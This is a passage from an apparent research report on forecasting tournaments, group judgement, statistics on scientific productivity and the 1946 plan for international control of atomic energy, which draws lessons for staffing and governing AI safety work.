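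The main comparison uses only the 280 groups with complete data, out of more than a thousand that could have formed. Stafford, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, calls the result compelling but wants another team to replicate it. Stafford also points out that the crowd failed when asked how many Roman emperors there were. The researchers counted 134, but the average first guess was 19.5, probably because people counted only the famous ones. One person who knows some Roman history can correct four others in a minute on such a question, but no one can do the same for a group estimating the chance of an event that has never happened.

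For an organisation with 20 advisers, the experiment suggests dividing them into four groups that don't confer with one another, then averaging the four answers. This is easy to try. Small panels also suit the supervision of AI systems, where people's time is scarce. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes tests with panels of three or four human judges, a size chosen partly for efficiency and partly because of this research.

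### Finding and training good forecasters

The best evidence that judgement can be taught comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania. Between 2011 and 2015 it competed against four other university teams in tournaments paid for by IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office by a certain date, and could revise them until the question closed.

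Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report on the first two years of a forecasting tournament, which covered 199 questions. In the first year they randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to different kinds of training and ways of working. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some worked in online teams of up to 25. The more effective kind of training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence.

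The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50 per cent to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The table shows average scores in the second year, when teams had at most 15 members, grouped by when people made their forecasts.

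| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Elite teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Midway through the period when a question was open, training lowered the error of people working alone by about 8 per cent, and teamwork lowered the error of untrained people by about 18 per cent. Training and teamwork together lowered error by 28 per cent. In each of the project's four years, training of no more than about an hour improved individuals' scores by 6 to 12 per cent compared with those of untrained individuals. Having taken part in an earlier year made no significant difference. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that teams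 also did better than individuals in all four years.

After the first year, the researchers formed five elite teams of 12 "superforecasters" from the five best performers in each of 12 experimental conditions, about 2 per cent of the total. These 60 people improved in the second year. If their success had been mostly luck, they would have slipped back towards the average, as Sohn did. Their error in the middle weeks was about half that of untrained people working alone.

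This doesn't show how much the elite teams themselves contributed. All 60 joined one, so there was no control group of equally good forecasters in ordinary teams or working alone. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 for ordinary teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) attributes their success to ability, task-specific skill, motivation and surroundings, and concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

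Good forecasters can be partly identified in advance. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) lists intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness among their traits. Intelligence predicted accuracy in all four years of the training experiment, but a test of open-mindedness, the trait closest to wisdom as psychologists define it, did not predict accuracy reliably. The strongest behavioural predictor was how often people revised their forecasts. An employer who wants good forecasters would therefore do better to let applicants forecast for a year and keep the best than to rely on a personality test.

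The project's success also depended on how it combined forecasts. Suppose several people each put an event at 70 per cent for partly different reasons. Someone who knew all their reasons would probably be more confident than any of them. The project therefore averaged the forecasts on a scale of odds and pushed the resulting probability towards 0 or 1. Squaring odds of 7 to 3, for instance, gives 49 to 9, or about 84 per cent. If the forecasters all relied on the same evidence, this adjustment would only produce an overconfident forecast. The project also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to better forecasters. In a 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues report an improvement of up to 60 per cent over a simple average.

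Training and teamwork gave little protection against surprises. One question was whether government forces would be in a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20 per cent and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer with a piece of broken glass. Mellers and colleagues report that trained teams scored 1.44 on average, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single question, but rare events matter most for dangerous technologies.

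### Who should be in the group

The superforecasters were both able and organised into teams, and psychologists disagree about which matters more. The best-known case for teamwork is Anita Woolley and colleagues' *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over scarce resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, much as individuals do on intelligence tests. A single factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in performance in the first of their two studies.

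This factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). It correlated slightly more with how well members could read emotions from photographs of people's eyes (0.26) and with the proportion of women (0.23). Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower. Even the correlation of 0.26 is weak, so the result gives little basis for choosing members.

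Other psychologists got different results. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 312 people (*Smart Groups of Smart People*, 2017), in which members' own intelligence explained about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Neither the proportion of women nor turn-taking made the predicted difference. Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis found no general factor in groups that communicated by text chat (*Not as Smart as We Think*, 2016). Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) examined the existing data and argued that the evidence for a general factor was weak. A few groups making little effort on every task, for example, could create the appearance of one.

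Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues answered the critics with a meta-analysis, *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021), covering 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and concluded that how a group worked together predicted its collective intelligence better than its members' individual skill. They also found that groups with more women did better because women scored higher at reading other people. The sample is much larger than the critics', but several of the original researchers took part and much of the data came from their own work.

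The sceptics have a good case that Woolley and colleagues' first results understated the importance of individual ability. There is broader support for the finding that good collaboration helps, since discussion also helped in Buenos Aires and in the forecasting tournament. None of these groups had to work together for years, and none had a member who could be fired for disagreeing with the boss, whereas a safety team inside a company may face both conditions.

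### How many people it takes to change a convention

People who judge a danger correctly may still be a minority, and some writers hope that a fairly small number of them could change how everyone else behaves. Damon Centola, Joshua Becker and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, a program paired members at random and showed both the same photograph of a face, and each typed a name for it. The pair earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Eventually everyone in a group used the same name.

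The researchers then added confederates who always typed a different name. When the confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the group, they failed to change the convention. At 25 per cent or slightly more (six people in a group of 24, for example), most of the others switched. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. The result agreed with a mathematical model in which people choose whichever name has worked most often in their recent encounters. The threshold in that model depends on how many past encounters people remember, so it is not always 25 per cent.

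Players in the game had no stake in which name won, because either paid the same as long as they agreed. In politics, people often gain or lose from the convention. An AI company whose profits depend on releasing models quickly won't adopt slower testing just because a quarter of its industry has. There may also be a committed minority on the other side, which the experiment excluded. Players also met at random as equals, whereas a chief executive or minister can keep a rule in place against the wishes of most of their staff.

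The experiment is a better guide to conventions that people mainly want to share, such as a common format for reporting accidents. Even for these, the 25 per cent refers to people who never give in, which is a much stricter condition than agreeing with a proposal.

### Experts and superforecasters on extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, 80 of them experts and the rest superforecasters, estimated the probability of human extinction and other disasters from AI, nuclear war, engineered diseases and other causes. They disagreed about these risks and had incentives to persuade one another.

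Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion did not change the views of AI experts or superforecasters much. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence to support what they already believed, especially on questions that would not be resolved in time to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

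The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated extinction risks as a priority, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of superforecasters. Some participants thought that written comment threads were a poor way to argue about such a complicated subject, and that people were tired by the time the two groups met. A better-run discussion might have brought the two groups closer to agreement.

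By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports almost no difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individuals in neither group beat the two simple rules of predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

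On AI both groups expected too little. The table shows the probability each gave to what actually happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test across many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

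The experts forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters did, but they did worse on climate technology. They expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. One explanation for both results is that experts expect faster progress in their own field than outsiders do, and this happened to be closer to the truth for AI. A panel for AI policy therefore shouldn't consist of superforecasters alone, however good their records in geopolitics.

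The people with the best short-range forecasts did not agree about extinction, so governments cannot simply follow them. The correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-term risk was close to zero for every risk.

More data of the same kind may not settle the matter, because forecasters of rare disasters are hard to score. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 5 per cent a year, there is a 60 per cent chance that ten years pass without one. After ten such years, a forecaster who said 0.1 per cent every year would have a better Brier score than one who correctly said 5 per cent.

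The tournament also left out much of what a person in charge would have to do. Its organisers chose the questions, whereas a regulator has to notice dangers nobody has asked about yet. Forecasting scores also do not measure differences in aims. Two people who agree on a 3 per cent chance of extinction may disagree completely about what to give up to reduce it.

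## Statistics on research: a few outstanding people or many ordinary ones

Scientific discoveries can take years, so group experiments are too short to test how people make them. Sociologists and economists instead study records of who published what, who cited it and how much the research cost. These records show that a small share of scientists produces a large share of the visible results, but researchers have disagreed for more than fifty years about whether science could manage without the others.

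### How unequal scientific output is

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the entries under each name in two reference works. One was a ten-year index to chemistry papers, from which he used only the letters A and B. The other was a history of physics that listed only outstanding contributions. In both, the number of authors with x works was roughly

y = C/x²

where C is the number of authors with a single work. Out of 1,000 authors, about 608 would have one work, 152 two, 68 three and only 6 ten.

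*Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (Bensman and Smolinsky, 2016) points out that Lotka left the most productive authors out of his calculation. Chemists with more than 30 works had written 17 per cent of the total, and one of them, the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden, had 346 entries. Lotka had some reason to treat such people separately, because he credited each joint work to its senior author alone, so Abderhalden's total included work by other people.

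*Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) puts the exponent at 2.84 for AI research, rather than 2. At 2.84, about 81 per cent of authors have one paper and about one in 850 has ten, compared with one in 165 under Lotka's original law.

In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a rule that, as *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) explains, half of all papers come from the square root of the number of authors. In a field of 100 authors, ten would write half the papers, and in a field of 10,000, a hundred would. If the rule holds, making a field a hundred times larger would produce only ten times as many of these very productive people.

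Lotka's data don't fit Price's rule. He counted 6,891 chemists, so the rule predicts that the top 83, the square root of that number, wrote half of the 22,934 works. Chemists with more than 30 works wrote 3,818 in total, so the top 83 wrote at most 3,818 + 83 × 30 = 6,308, or less than 28 per cent. The same calculation for his 1,325 physicists gives at most 31 per cent for the top 36. *Price distribution*, a 1985 article that turned the rule into an exact probability distribution, found no empirical support for it.

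Output is still very unequal. *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing* (2013) reports that the most productive 20 per cent of authors wrote about 80 per cent of a century of physics papers, when credit for joint papers is divided among the co-authors. Rankings of individuals depend heavily on how joint papers are counted. Of the fifty authors with the most papers, only one stayed on the list once papers with fifty or more authors were excluded.

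Large differences in research output may come from much smaller differences in talent. In a 1957 study of publications and patents at American laboratories, William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, suggested that a scientist needs several abilities, such as choosing a good problem and recognising a result, and that their effects multiply. Someone 50 per cent better than a colleague in each of eight abilities would then produce 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much. If so, help with one weak ability, such as writing, could raise a person's output considerably.

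*And, not or*, an article on the quality and quantity of publications, discusses two other explanations. Some scientists may have an inborn "sacred spark", or early success may build a reputation that leads to more success. If reputation is the main cause, more scientists could become stars than actually do.

### The dispute over the Ortega hypothesis

Scientists can publish a lot without helping anyone else discover anything, so in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972) the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole examined whose work physicists had used. They named the hypothesis after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who had written that experimental science owed much of its progress to mediocre men. If great advances rest on many small discoveries by ordinary scientists, the best papers should often cite those scientists.

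The Coles took the most-cited paper by each of 84 physicists and looked at its references. Nintil's blog essay on the dispute, *Newton hypothesis*, gives the results. Physicists at nine leading departments made up 21 per cent of the profession but received 60 per cent of the citations. Those with at least one honorary award made up 26 per cent and received 70 per cent. Less important papers also relied disproportionately on the elite.

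The Coles tentatively concluded from this that science might advance just as fast with fewer scientists. They expected the objection that 15 to 20 per cent of the work cited in important papers came from outside the elite, and answered that ordinary scientists are easier to replace. Few people could have done the work of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, but many could have done that of someone he cited once. This shows that no particular ordinary scientist is essential, but the Coles did not call ordinary work unnecessary, and a field with a hundred routine tasks may still need a hundred people to do them.

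*Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff, 2010) repeated the test on a far larger scale, using papers published in 2003 in four broad fields, including about 249,000 in the life sciences. In every field, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers cited earlier top papers more often than other papers did. The difference was large in the life and health sciences and much smaller in the physical and social sciences.

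Scientists might cite famous papers just because they are famous. Bornmann and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only references to papers a year old, before anyone could know how successful those papers would be, and found much the same pattern. But scientists would still have known which authors and laboratories were famous. The top papers also cited a good deal of middling work, and Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the top papers could have been written without it.

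Citations are also an incomplete record of influence. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts argued in 1986 that scientists fail to cite much of what they rely on. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity, for instance, has no references. Technicians and instrument makers seldom appear in reference lists, although experiments depend on them.

A citation doesn't prove that the citing author read the work. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, traced how later articles used the Coles' quotation from Ortega. Of seven articles that repeated it, six also repeated three small copying errors, so most of the writers had probably taken it from another article. Ortega also didn't hold the view named after him. He counted all modern scientists among the mediocre masses, because they were narrow specialists, and wanted a cultivated minority to lead society.

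Stephen Cole later changed his mind about shrinking science. In *Little science, big science revisited* (1985), he and G. S. Meyer studied new assistant professors of physics at American universities between 1963 and 1975, when hiring rose sharply and then fell. The share whose work was cited within three years stayed roughly constant, whereas it should have fallen among those hired in the years of heavy hiring if universities had lowered their standards. The number of contributing physicists therefore rose in proportion to the number hired.

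One citation in three years is a low bar, so the result doesn't show that the number of great discoverers also grew in proportion. Many recruits contributed little by the same measure. Nintil quotes Cole and Meyer's finding that 45 per cent of those hired between 1963 and 1965 received no citations over 11 years.

A field may need many entrants even if an elite makes most of the advances. Suppose one newcomer in fifty will make an important discovery, but nobody can tell which one. A field that wants ten such people has to admit 500, even if the other 490 produce little that lasts. If selectors could choose newcomers who were twice as likely to make such a discovery, 250 would be enough. The Coles believed in 1972 that university departments could recognise applicants with high potential. Nintil finds stronger evidence that a minority of scientists contributes most of the progress than that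 funders can pick that minority in advance.

### What happened when star scientists died

The economist Pierre Azoulay and several co-authors studied the unexpected deaths of eminent scientists to learn how a field would have developed without its leading people, which citation counts cannot show. Such deaths are close to a natural experiment because their causes have nothing to do with how well the research is going.

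*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied the collaborators of 112 academic stars in the life sciences who died early. The collaborators' output of papers, weighted by the journals' influence, fell by 5 to 8 per cent on average afterwards and did not recover. The loss depended more on whether a collaborator worked on similar topics to the star than on whether they had worked in the same place, which suggests that the star had mainly been a source of ideas.

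A lasting loss of 5 to 8 per cent is considerable when a star has dozens of collaborators, but most of the collaborators' work continued. The figure excludes the discoveries the star would have made, as well as everyone who had never worked with the star, and they reacted quite differently.

In 2019, Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin examined these outsiders by comparing the subfields of 452 eminent biomedical scientists who had died prematurely with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published fewer papers in these subfields, while papers by people who had never collaborated with them rose by about 8 per cent. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

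Few of the stars had the power to block rivals directly, for example by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem mostly to have been reluctant to challenge a star in the star's own field. They were also slower to enter a field where the star's former collaborators served as editors or grant reviewers.

A star can therefore make close colleagues more productive while discouraging people with different ideas. Elite scientists may receive so many citations partly because others stay out of their subfields, which makes the citation tests harder to interpret. But the stars may have created the subfields that newcomers later entered, so this evidence does not show that biomedicine was better off without them.

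### Rising effort, larger teams and crowded fields

Even if every additional scientist contributes something, each may contribute less than the one before. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this for Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. They started from a simple equation:

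growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The growth rate had stayed at about 35 per cent a year since the early 1970s, while the number of researchers had grown 18-fold. Research productivity had therefore fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level, halving about every ten years. Across the whole American economy, it halved about every 13 years.

Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so a more expensive laboratory counts as more researchers even if it employs no more people. Their result also depends on measuring progress in percentages. If progress is measured instead by the number of transistors added each year, a researcher now achieves far more than in 1971, because each doubling adds twice as many transistors as the one before.

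Economists also disagree about why research productivity has fallen. Bloom and colleagues think the easier ideas are found first. Bhattacharya and Packalen (2020), in *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives*, blame the reliance on citations to judge scientists, which changes what researchers choose to work on. If they are right, better incentives could restore some of the lost productivity without a larger workforce.

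Scientists have also moved into larger teams. A study of 19.9 million articles, which *The Science of Collaboration* describes, found that single authors wrote nearly half of science and engineering papers in 1955, whereas teams wrote about 80 per cent by 2000. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, asked whether large teams do the same kind of work as small ones. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014, and gave each a disruption score:

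D = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only the references. If ten later works cite the paper alone, four cite both and six cite only its references, D is (10 − 4)/20, or 0.3. A score near 1 means the paper has replaced its sources as a starting point for later work. A negative score means later works mostly cite the paper together with its sources.

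Papers by larger teams tended to score lower for disruptiveness. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the most-cited 5 per cent, but 72 per cent more likely to write one among the most disruptive 5 per cent. The same people also tended to do less disruptive work when they joined larger teams, so a preference among unconventional people for working alone does not fully explain the difference.

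One weakness of the score is that a long reference list lowers D even if the paper's idea is new, because later authors have more chances to cite one of the references. Large teams may also take on problems that small ones cannot, such as testing a drug on thousands of patients. Wu and colleagues concluded that science needs both small and large teams.

A field can also have too many papers for anyone to follow. Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021). The most-cited 1 per cent of papers in electrical and electronic engineering received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it produced 100,000. The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in large fields, and a new paper was less likely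 ever to join it.

Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too much to read fall back on papers that everyone already knows. Alternatively, large fields may have more users of standard methods, who all cite the same few papers. Physics Today's *It's all too much* rejects this explanation, at least for physics, because the most-cited papers in one leading journal, *Applied Physics Letters*, are not about methods. A stable list of most-cited papers could also mean that researchers in a mature field have settled its main questions. Citations alone cannot show whether they have done so or are overlooking good new ideas.

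### From academic science to AI safety

AI safety needs new ideas, because nobody knows how to align very capable AI systems. It also needs people to test each new model, repeat earlier experiments and maintain the software that others use. Wu and colleagues' results support using small, separate teams to develop new ideas. Routine testing requires more people as the number of models grows. Citations are a poor measure of this work, because a careful test that finds nothing wrong may not be cited.

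The AI safety field is probably too small for the crowding that Chu and Evans found. Its roughly 1,100 full-time equivalents would each have to publish nine papers a year to produce 10,000 together. But machine learning as a whole is much larger, so new safety research may still go unnoticed among other AI papers.

Azoulay's findings point to a likelier problem, which is that the same few people in a young field may lead the main research groups, advise the funders and judge newcomers' proposals. They can discourage other approaches without intending to. Funders could reduce that risk by reserving some money for people with no ties to the leading groups and having outsiders review their proposals. This is an inference from biomedicine, where researchers can usually tell within a few years whether a new approach works, which alignment researchers often cannot do.

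The number of people needed is harder to infer. Bloom and colleagues' results suggest that if the easier problems are solved first, a plan based on today's progress per researcher will underestimate how many are needed. But their examples are mostly established industries with a clear measure of success. A young field might become more productive as it grows, for example because researchers develop better methods and tools that everyone can use.

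Data on academic science are a worse guide to governance than to research. Progress in discovery depends mostly on the best work, but safe inspection and reactor operation do not, so the unequal output of scientists doesn't help much in deciding how many inspectors or operators a society needs. Inspectors' successes are also hard to measure, because nobody can count the accidents that a well-run agency prevented. Poor work does far more damage in these jobs as well, since a reactor operator who fails to recognise a fault may cause an accident, while a physicist whose papers are never cited costs a university only a salary.

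## Histories of small expert groups: nuclear control, genetic engineering and smallpox

Three cases give some direct evidence on how a few experts can govern a dangerous technology. In 1946 five consultants planned the international control of atomic energy. In 1975 about 140 people met in California to agree on precautions for genetic engineering, and from 1967 a small office in Geneva coordinated the eradication of smallpox. The nuclear plan failed. The other two efforts largely succeeded, but both small groups depended on a much larger number of people and on institutions willing to act on their advice.

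### Five consultants and the atomic bomb

At the start of 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The United Nations was about to create a commission on controlling atomic energy, and the American government needed a proposal to bring to it. The Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee of five under his deputy, Dean Acheson. One member was General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb. The committee wanted a thorough analysis first, so on 23 January it appointed a board of five consultants who could give most of their time to the problem.

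The chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public corporation that built dams and sold electricity. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a physicist, had directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bomb. The others were Chester Barnard, the president of a telephone company; Charles Thomas, the technical director of the chemical company Monsanto; and Harry Winne, an engineer and vice-president at General Electric. Groves had opposed appointing this board and tried to install one more to his liking, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).

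The five worked on almost nothing else for more than seven weeks. They visited Los Alamos and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and they had unlimited access to secret information. They also drew on many others, including a technical committee of ten specialists who had studied inspection for the War Department. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, recall that they started with very different views and expected only to list some alternatives. After a month they agreed on the essentials of a plan, and they believed that others who studied the facts as closely would also agree.

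The group may have agreed partly because Oppenheimer taught the other members about atomic energy. He also wrote much of the report. Zaidi and Dafoe describe his colleagues as knowing very little about the subject beforehand. That is probably an overstatement, since Winne had taken part in the Manhattan Project, as Wu (1972) notes in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress. But none of the others knew as much as Oppenheimer about how a bomb worked.

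### Why inspection alone would repel able people

The board began with the most common idea at the time, which was that countries would promise not to build atomic bombs and international inspectors would check that they kept the promise. Its five members unanimously concluded that this would not be enough. A country that wants atomic power has to do much of the same work as one that wants bombs, from mining uranium to running reactors. An inspector at a lawful plant would therefore have to work out whether its owners were secretly diverting material, and to do that would need to understand the plant as well as its operators do.

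Barnard and colleagues doubted that such people would take the job. They cited an estimate that 300 inspectors would be needed to guard a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers. The inspectors would audit accounts, check instruments and question people of every rank, always looking for signs of bad faith. The board called the inspectors' motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". It thought the work might attract the kind of man who had enforced Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. By contrast, able young people had joined airlines because they saw the industry growing and expected to grow with it.

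Good inspectors would be hard to keep. They would be foreigners with special privileges, prying into industrial secrets. The board expected Americans to find them as obnoxious as anyone else would, and it thought this resentment would damage the inspectors' morale and loyalty. Their knowledge would also go out of date. Nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of, so an agency that did no research would soon fail to recognise new dangers.

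The board's remedy was to give the agency the interesting work. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and the dangerous reactors, and do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do safer work under licence, such as making radioactive materials for medicine. Its staff would then do much of the inspection in the course of other jobs. A geologist surveying for ore might find an illegal mine, and an engineer advising at a licensed reactor could tell whether someone had altered it.

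This arrangement also reduced the amount of inspection needed. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is illegal whatever its owner intends, and finding a mine is much easier than finding out what somebody plans to do with the ore. The board expected to need no large or systematic inspection beyond the control of raw materials. Enforcement therefore takes fewer and less expert people when a rule forbids something visible rather than a hidden purpose.

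The board's evidence about recruitment was thin, consisting mostly of analogies and the members' experience of running large organisations. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has managed to recruit professional inspectors, although it also helps countries use nuclear technology and so is not purely a police force. The remedy also has a drawback, because people who develop a technology may be slow to see its dangers or admit them. In 1974 Congress voted to break up the US Atomic Energy Commission, largely because critics thought that one body should not both promote nuclear power and regulate it. An agency could avoid some of this conflict by giving its inspectors research to do without making them responsible for the industry's success.

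### From the board's plan to Baruch's

The board called its report "a place to begin", but its members had no say in what happened next. In March 1946 President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to represent the United States on the UN commission. Baruch knew little about atomic energy, but Congress and conservative voters trusted him, and any treaty would need their support.

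Baruch objected to being a "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan. His advisers included two bankers, John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt, and a mining engineer. He asked the board and Acheson's committee to remain available, but they declined to continue under him, partly because they wanted to be free to oppose him in public. Hancock thought scientists were too inflexible for politics. The people who had spent seven weeks learning the subject therefore took little part in the negotiations, apart from some meetings.

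On 14 June Baruch presented a plan that kept the international authority but added punishments for violators. He insisted that no country should be able to use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape punishment. Acheson and others thought this was pointless to fight over, because if a great power broke the treaty, the rest would be free to respond as they liked, even by going to war. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first agree to ban atomic bombs and destroy the existing ones within three months, and would work out a system of control separately.

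Neither side conceded much. American officials disagreed among themselves about the veto but never considered concessions on the main proposal, according to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy. On 31 December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that largely followed the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. The talks went on until November 1949, by which time the Soviets had tested their own bomb.

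### What wiser drafters could have changed

The board made at least one technical mistake. It hoped that reactor fuel could be "denatured" by mixing in a different isotope (a variant of the same element) to spoil the fuel for bombs but not for power. Countries could then run their own power reactors fairly safely. The board acknowledged in its report that a government could remove the added isotope with great effort. Zaidi and Dafoe still judge that the plan relied too heavily on a speculative idea, and that the drafters could plausibly have foreseen the problem. Groves and several scientists criticised the idea soon after the report came out.

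The idea was Oppenheimer's, and colleagues who had learned their physics from him were badly placed to challenge it. A second board working separately, or a reviewer who disliked the plan, might have caught the mistake before publication.

Wiser drafters might also have paid more attention to what the Soviet Union would accept. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining power was American ignorance of its uranium and scientific progress, and that Baruch's version required it to reveal both before the United States gave up anything. Henry Stimson, the wartime Secretary of War, had suggested involving the Soviet Union in atomic development soon after the war, before suspicion hardened.

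Even a better plan would probably have failed. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, five months before the board first met. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, quotes Gromyko as saying forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. The United States also had reason to keep its bombs, because it was rapidly sending its soldiers home and relied on them to deter a Soviet attack on Europe. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Soviet leaders like a threat to their survival.

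Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes, and that better policymaking alone would probably not have prevented it. Wu is more cautious and finds it difficult to say whether changing one or several factors would have altered the result. Zaidi and Dafoe's case is strong because Stalin's decision came first, but it rests on a single episode that nobody can rerun.

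Better judgement could have changed the American side more than the Soviet one. American estimates of the time the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ranged from 5 to 25 years. Atomic scientists had warned that it would take only a few years, and they were closer to the truth than Groves, who thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the good uranium ore. A military plan of January 1946 assumed the air force had 196 atomic bombs, but the whole country had about seven. Leaders who overestimated the size of their arsenal and how long their monopoly would last had little reason to compromise. The necessary knowledge existed, but secrecy and rivalry kept it from many decision-makers.

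Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their study partly for people thinking about AI, but they warn that nuclear technology is an imperfect comparison. States controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies develop most AI. AI also has many more users, and entering the field is cheaper. The 1946 plan depended on uranium being essential to making a bomb. An agency for AI would need to control a similarly scarce input, most likely advanced computer chips. Without such an input, it would need many more inspectors, who would have to make harder judgements.

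### The scientists at Asilomar

Molecular biologists had more power over their technology in the 1970s than the atomic scientists had over theirs, because they still did the work themselves. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a fairly simple way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Many laboratories would soon be able to make such combinations, called recombinant DNA, without anyone's permission.

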